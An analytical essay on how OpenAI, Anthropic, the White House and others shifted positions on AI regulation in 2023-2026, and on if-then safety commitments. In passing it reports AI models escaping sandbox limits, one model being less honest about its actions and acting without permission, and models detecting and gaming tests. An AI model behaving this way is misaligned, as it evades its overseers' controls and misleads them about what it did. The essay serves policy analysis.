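OpenAI changed direction twice. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical", and proposed an agency with the power to grant and revoke licences for the most capable models. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful AI. Two months earlier OpenAI had asked the White House to protect companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), prepared for a February summit in Paris, also covered commitments that were not legally binding.

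The first reversal looks more like a response to incentives than to evidence about danger. Models had become more capable since 2023, which if anything strengthened the original case for licences. Altman's argument was about competition with China, and he did have new evidence of that competition, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an impressive model in January 2025. But he hadn't said in 2023 that a strong rival would change his mind. Lighter rules would also save OpenAI money, and a president who opposed AI regulation had just taken office.

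A critic, jeanne-s, doubts that OpenAI's real position changed much, arguing that the company always claimed to want regulation while opposing binding rules. OpenAI's 2024 opposition to SB 1047, a California safety bill, supports this view. The company argued that the federal government should make such rules, though Congress was not close to passing any.

The second reversal came on 9 September 2026, when OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. It also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. OpenAI said it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities" (The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

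That explanation fits the dates. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

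The Hugging Face attack in July can't explain the whole change, because OpenAI had started to move before it. In June, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo, and OpenAI published its plan for mandatory federal testing. On 15 July, before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI, Lehane (2026) welcomed safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. So the main change in September was OpenAI's support for particular bills it had previously refused to endorse.

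The attack also gave OpenAI a reason to think AI was more dangerous, and it turned public anger on the company just as it was preparing to sell shares. Sincere concern or self-interest would probably have led OpenAI to call for rules. NDTV also reports that critics close to the White House suspect both OpenAI and Anthropic of regulatory capture, though OpenAI's exemption for small developers partly addresses that concern.

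OpenAI gave up more through decisions about its own models than through its lobbying. It paused the training of its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions in September. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests was less honest with users about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the *Wall Street Journal* on both decisions. thezvi adds that Altman treated the cancellation as normal business, because users wouldn't have liked the model. If so, OpenAI gave up less by cancelling the release than it seemed to, and the pause is better evidence of its sincerity.

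However, a company that has slowed down on its own has a new reason to want mandatory rules, because they would slow its rivals too. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a version of this argument from OpenAI, that shared standards would let companies keep developing better models without putting the most careful companies at a disadvantage. Fear of AI and commercial self-interest both lead to support for mandatory rules, so the four questions can't distinguish between them here.

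Altman's stated belief about the danger of AI hardly changed. In 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. But he went from proposing licences to calling government approval disastrous, and his company later asked for mandatory tests. His fear of extinction alone was not enough to predict which of these policies he would support in a given year.

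### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

Brockman's decision not to give Leading the Future a second $25 million is easier to explain. The network opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" (quoted in Reuters, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026). OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) that Brockman and his wife had supported the network personally and that no outside political group spoke for the company.

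This didn't satisfy the staff. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal messages. Employees warned that Brockman's support for the network was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive researchers to Anthropic, according to a summary of Lovely's report in Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026).

By the end of September, Brockman had told colleagues that the network "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction. He had "no plans to donate more at this time", according to the *New York Times*, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. Nothing in that message suggests that he now thought the network was wrong about regulation. He could also say that his view had never changed, because he wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". By keeping the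 second $25 million, he gave up some political influence but no money, and the pressure from staff is enough to explain his decision.

### The White House

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In May 2026, White House officials were considering a government review of models before release. *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026) describes how Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the review to the Food and Drug Administration's checks on medicines. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) covers the order that followed in June.

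The table lists what the administration did, and whether each step compelled AI companies to do anything.

| Date | Action | Compulsory for AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vance dismisses safety worries in Paris | no |
| December 2025 | Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws | no |
| May 2026 | Officials consider review before release | no |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump asks companies for up to 30 days' access before release | no |
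| 12 to 30 June 2026 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | yes |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six executives sign an accord on safety controls | no |
| November 2026 | Trump opposes strict regulation at a summit in China | no |
| 3 December 2026 | Officials and companies set dates for carrying out the accord | no |

New evidence came just before the change in May. Frazier points to tests by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which found that an unskilled attacker could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI to carry out extensive cyberattacks. Both companies held back general access to the models. Vance hadn't said in Paris what would justify government checks. But the idea of a review wasn't entirely new, because Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for officials to evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

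The June order shows how limited the change was. The Internet Governance Project (2026) notes that Trump used the same document to praise America's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and to ask for early access to models. He also denied that he was creating a licensing system. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off access for everyone until the department lifted the controls.

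In August, officials met the largest AI companies to clear up confusion about the rules for advanced models, but they kept the rulebook private, which annoyed smaller laboratories (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

Under the September accord, each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that monitoring, works with an outside auditor and has a board committee oversee the whole system. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common testing method and names no government auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

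The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first review by their board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those reviews will be the first chance to see whether the accord has any effect.

Voters were angry about data centres before the midterms, which gave Trump a reason to appear to act. But the executives he met that week had given more than $220 million to his super PAC and related projects, according to an analysis by the advocacy group Public Citizen that Common Dreams describes. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* reports that Brockman alone gave $25 million in 2025. A voluntary accord responds to the voters while placing little burden on the donors and almost none on Trump.

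The administration seems to have raised its estimate of the danger, at least for cyberattacks, but it still disliked binding rules. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI on the day he signed the accord, the Associated Press reported. That month, Vance told AI companies that if they really had created a Frankenstein's monster, they should deal with it themselves and not ask the government for regulation, according to RMF24's *„Nie odpowiadasz przed rządami”. Bot AI napisał manifest, który zaniepokoił ekspertów*. In November, Trump told other leaders that people should be careful with superintelligence but that the United States opposed any strict regulation of it, Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* reports.

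### Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei had already warned about catastrophe for years when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. In the essay, he argued that AI companies should deliberately pace their progress so that safety research can catch up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first.

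Amodei had changed his mind about whether a slowdown was possible. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies or authoritarian states would continue. By June, Anthropic was saying that slower development worldwide would probably be good if it could be arranged. Gizmodo reports that the company based this on internal evidence that its models were helping to build their successors. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that such self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

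Amodei also came closer than the others to saying in advance what would change his position. In January he suggested that keeping advanced chips from authoritarian rivals could give democracies enough of a lead to slow down slightly and build AI more carefully. He still wanted democracies to stay ahead, so he would have much less reason to support slowing down if China were about to overtake them.

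It is harder to judge how much Anthropic gave up. It delayed the first stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks, and InfoCom reports that it made this decision independently of any security incidents. But a company in the lead can gain from a general slowdown, because its rivals have less chance to catch up. At the end of September, thezvi argued that OpenAI's cancelled release had left Anthropic strong enough to hold back for a while. Amodei couldn't have counted on that when he wrote the essay, though, because OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra and hadn't yet cancelled its successor.

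### Whether the two sides collapsed in May 2026

Frazier, a law scholar, welcomed the White House's change as the "overdue" collapse of the division between accelerationists and doomers. He argued that the choice had always been false, because someone can want AI to spread quickly and still want hospitals, banks and water systems to prepare before companies release tools that could be used to attack them. He works with the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes new regulation, but he wants Congress to create a mandatory review with an expiry date, a combination the labels don't predict.

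May is a doubtful date for the collapse, because Bristow and colleagues had rejected a two-camp picture in 2024 and OpenAI had urged candidates in January to drop both labels (Jones, 2026, *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*). Some people also moved the other way in May. Two days after Frazier's essay appeared, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, replaced the state's 2024 AI law with a weaker one that relies on notices to the public. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the old law (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). Even this may not have been a change of mind, because Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original.

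Leading the Future and Public First kept funding opposite approaches to regulation in the midterms until November, a fight that a collapse should also have ended. By the end of September, the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had come to agree on one point, that someone outside an AI company should check its most capable models. They still disagreed about whether the government should be able to make a company submit to those checks or act on the results.

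The Internet Governance Project described the same summer as a collision between two narratives, one in which AI could escape human control, so countries should slow down together, and another in which America is in a race with China and should speed up. It said the Trump administration "wobbles between the two, unpredictably and incoherently". Trump's November speech fits that description, since he asked for caution but rejected strict regulation. But his administration was more predictable than the description suggests. Apart from the June export controls, it accepted checks that the companies agreed to and rejected those that a law would force on them.

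The Internet Governance Project also finds it incoherent to seek a global agreement on pacing while denying China advanced chips. The two policies can be compatible, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while competing in almost everything else. Still, China has less reason to join an agreement that would preserve its disadvantage. Trump showed little interest in such an agreement, and rejected calls to work with China on AI safety within days of a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

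The argument about compulsion will soon move to a new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that the party hadn't settled how to handle AI. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. As written, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, proposed in November letting stricter state laws stand.

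Around the start of December, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, a few hours after Amodei presented his own legislative proposals on pacing. InfoCom reports that a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each limit. OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures it has published. Altman and Brockman didn't say who would enforce the limits. The proposal was a change of position for Brockman, whose $25 million had helped elect opponents of strict AI rules.

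## Stating in advance what evidence would change a policy

Hinton, Musk and Altman all changed course between 2023 and 2026, and none of them had said beforehand what would make them do so. Other people had to guess whether they changed because of evidence or convenience. A company or government can make its own changes easier to judge by stating in advance what evidence would change its policy and what it would then do. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2023. By 2026 both had models at or near danger levels they had described, so the practice now has a short track record.

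### The evidence dilemma

Governments often regulate a product after they have seen the harm it does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the difficulty of doing this with AI the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A legislature that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

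Whether it is safe to wait for evidence before writing a rule depends on how early the evidence will appear. Suppose writing the rule and building the safeguards takes 18 months. If clear evidence of a danger appears six months before the first disaster, a legislature that waits for it will be a year late. If the evidence appears three years ahead, lawmakers can wait for it and will probably write a better rule. So two people can agree about the size of a risk but disagree about waiting, because they expect different amounts of warning.

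Tests before release ought to provide some of that warning, but they have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often detect tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Forecasts don't give clear warning either, because Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically.

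### How much proof to demand

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argue that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before they adopt a "highly committal" policy. They also call for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do without it. If a chatbot only repeats instructions that any search engine would find, restricting it burdens honest users while protecting almost nobody. A larger group led by Bommasani returned to the subject in *Science* in 2025.

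People with quite different outlooks have asked for more evidence, so wanting policy to follow the evidence doesn't show which camp someone is in. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wanted regulators to understand the marginal risks before departing from existing rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appealed to science when he vetoed the safety bill SB 1047. Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the probability of catastrophe because there is no past data to check them against.

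Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much proof favours inaction, partly because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what they can measure easily, and many of them have taken money from the companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 authors had business ties that the 2024 essay didn't list. (The essay later acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't say what they were.)

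Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with earlier campaigns against regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is weaker than it looks because they picked cases in which the danger turned out to be real. An industry facing a baseless scare would also ask for more evidence, so the request is little evidence either way about whether a danger is real. The argument about biased evidence is better because it applies even if everyone is sincere.

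Casper and colleagues are most useful where they distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning the release of a certain model. Process rules limit how they do it, for example by making them register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with a process rule, because the rule produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them in February 2025, and the United States had adopted one, a government institute that studies AI.

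An accelerationist could object that paperwork slows companies down and that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, though that is less convincing for a small company that has promised nothing. They add that if stricter rules follow, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers. Anyone who says she wants policy to follow evidence will find that answer hard to reject.

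The two groups of researchers agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, incident reports and monitoring, but didn't say what regulators should do with them. Bommasani and Casper both helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. The distinction between process and substance also applies to the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over whether the government should be able to block a model after testing it. More information doesn't settle that dispute, because someone still has to decide what to do when a model tests badly.

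### The parts of a conditional commitment

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky explains one way to decide in advance what evidence would change a policy. An if-then commitment specifies a capability, a test for it, a threshold and an action. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and his main example concerns chemical and biological weapons.

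| Part | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| Capability | Advising someone without relevant expertise on how to make and release a weapon of mass destruction |
| Test | Anything from exam questions to laboratory trials with harmless substitutes |
| Threshold | The person would have a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10% |
| Action | Release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it; otherwise don't release or even keep it |

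The test is the hardest part to get right. Ideally, researchers would give ordinary educated people about $50,000, six months and access to the AI, and compare them with a group that had only search engines and textbooks. This would measure the marginal risk that Bommasani's group asked about, but nobody can run it, because it would involve making and releasing weapons. Developers mostly rely on quick tests that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test probably can't do the hard task, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a safety margin by acting when test results suggest the threshold is near.

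### Why people with opposite forecasts can sign

A conditional commitment can suit people who expect the danger soon as well as people who think it will never come. The first group expects the commitment to bring in safeguards when they are needed. The second group, Karnofsky writes, might expect the commitment to amount to "little beyond running evaluations".

Suppose, for illustration, that the tests cost $10 million and a pause would cost $1 billion. A sceptic who sees a 1% chance that any model reaches the threshold expects to pay $20 million, half for the tests and half for the 1% chance of a pause. A worried colleague who puts the chance at 60% expects to pay $610 million, but she thinks the pause would prevent something far more expensive. An immediate pause would cost $1 billion whichever of them is right, so the sceptic has a strong reason to prefer the conditional pause.

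She also has to trust the test. If it had a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, her expected cost would rise from $20 million to about $119 million. Her colleague would worry more about a test that missed a real danger. They could agree on the form of the commitment and still disagree about how to run the evaluation, though experiments can help resolve that disagreement.

The labels are weaker predictors of people's positions here than on an unconditional pause. A safety advocate and an accelerationist could agree on what a developer should do if a model reached the threshold, and disagree only about whether one will. Karnofsky thinks this approach could also help the debate over open-weight models, by shifting it from whether they are good or bad to which abilities would make one too dangerous to publish.

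Some people would still refuse to make conditional commitments. Karnofsky accepts that no test can fully rule out a dangerous ability, so the framework will probably never be cautious enough for those who think the danger is enormous and close. Others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh the costs and benefits of an innovation in advance. Conditional commitments also don't suit harms that build up through many small incidents, which include much of what AI ethics researchers care about.

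Another objection is that people may not act when the evidence they named appears. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have now done or nearly done these things, so companies should pause. It's easy to choose a threshold after something has crossed it, and nobody had promised to pause at this one. But the post fairly challenges anyone who would have called such behaviour alarming in 2020 and now considers it normal.

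### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first prominent attempt to put the idea into practice. It required the company to have stricter safeguards ready as a model's abilities reached higher danger levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind.

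In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, including programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers. In its account of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop these protections. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

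Anthropic also changed its thresholds and safeguards over time. In October 2024 it decided that early signs that a model could copy itself and act independently would lead to more tests, and no longer automatically to stricter safeguards. In the month it activated the stronger protections, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to stop. It explained that the relevant danger was many people using a model without its safeguards, which they were more likely to achieve by tricking the model than by stealing it.

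Both changes may have been reasonable, since a company that learns more about a danger should correct a badly chosen threshold. But Anthropic wrote the rule, ran the tests and edited the rule, so outsiders had trouble telling whether it was correcting a mistake or weakening its commitment.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the general promise to pause. An appendix sets out when the company still commits to delay a "highly capable" model.

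| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
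| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Try hard to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close race with a careless competitor | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other three. The situation it describes may be the most dangerous, because both companies would feel pressure to hurry. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should (Anthropic 2026, log of changes).

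Anthropic gave three reasons for the revision. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so the tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Second, the federal government had moved slowly on safety. Third, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that later levels required. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the strictest level of security "currently not possible".

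These reasons rest on Anthropic's argument that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic already knew about its competitors in 2023. It also acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". Anthropic removed the promise because it expected that keeping it would become a mistake.

According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders consider this a broken commitment, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Karnofsky, now at Anthropic but writing for himself, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves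 to the mast".

He answers the charge of deception better than the complaint about reliability. If a company can withdraw a promise before it has to act on it, the promise is closer to a forecast of the company's behaviour. People who relied on this one now know how much it could change in under three years.

The remaining commitments also depend on ambiguous terms. In the February version, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the 2018 to 2024 rate. In April, Anthropic specified that this meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. METR's November finding about faster AI development at Anthropic sounds similar to this threshold, but someone would have to decide whether the test scores behind it represent overall capabilities.

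Anthropic has slowed down without a prior commitment that required it to. It delayed its next training run by six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly. They are evidence that the company will sometimes give up speed, but competitors and regulators can't plan around a pause it didn't announce in advance.

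### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk. As Karnofsky quotes it, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and had to stop developing it if it still scored critical.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Earlier, in August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls.

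This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke a promise. It has revised the framework since 2023, and even the original rule applied to a model's score after safeguards, so OpenAI could argue that refusals and restricted access had lowered the risk enough. Still, someone who read the 2023 rule and then heard that a model had reached Critical might well have expected a halt. Instead, OpenAI judged its own safeguards and then gave the model a restricted release.

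OpenAI paused training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra later that month because of how its models behaved. A threshold based on what a model can do doesn't cover a model that does something its developer forbade. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that the risks people prepare for may not turn out to be the most important ones. A better commitment would cover behaviour as well as ability, for example by requiring a pause whenever an agent leaves its test environment.

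### What makes a commitment hold

A company that measures its own models can interpret an unclear result in its own favour, even without meaning to. Outside testers have less reason to do so, provided the company can't choose or dismiss them freely. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company consults on policy changes, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's safety targets still depend partly on self-assessment. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal, which it had set and judged itself, almost three months early by building a system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards.

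A model that recognises tests can mislead outside testers too, so a commitment also has to specify what happens when the result is unclear. Anthropic has sometimes treated an unclear result as a reason to add safeguards, which is the cautious choice. If a commitment leaves this open, the company will have to decide when it has the most to lose by being cautious.

Breaking a promise also has to cost a company more than keeping it. If a pause costs $2 billion and a broken promise costs $500 million in lost customers and staff, a company that cares only about money will break the promise. Anthropic now has shareholders who may object to long delays. Its reputation is a reason to keep its promises, since signers of the MisAnthropic Statement and other critics have faulted it for weakening them.

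Hiring can add to this pressure. Amodei has asked recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then became more interested in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this effect but worries that candidates will name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

Courts could give developers another reason to follow the thresholds they set. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in a lawsuit. They propose requiring developers to document their safety work and letting courts compare it with what similar companies do. A developer that ignored its own threshold would then have to explain why its competitors had been more careful.

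Even a promise that requires sacrifice may not last if rivals are free to ignore it. Karnofsky suggested an escape clause for companies whose less careful competitors are about to overtake them. Such clauses make a promise easier to sign, but they can also leave each company waiting for the others to act first. If every developer promised only to be as careful as its competitors, they could all keep the promise without being careful.

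A law could end the waiting by binding all the developers at once. Karnofsky always expected voluntary commitments to need regulation behind them. But a national law wouldn't bind developers abroad. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* proposes a treaty that powerful countries would sign now, but that would take effect only if someone found specified dangerous abilities in a leading model. Countries that disagree about the danger could sign it for the same reason the sceptic and her colleague could. They would still need a way to check on one another and enough warning to stop in time.
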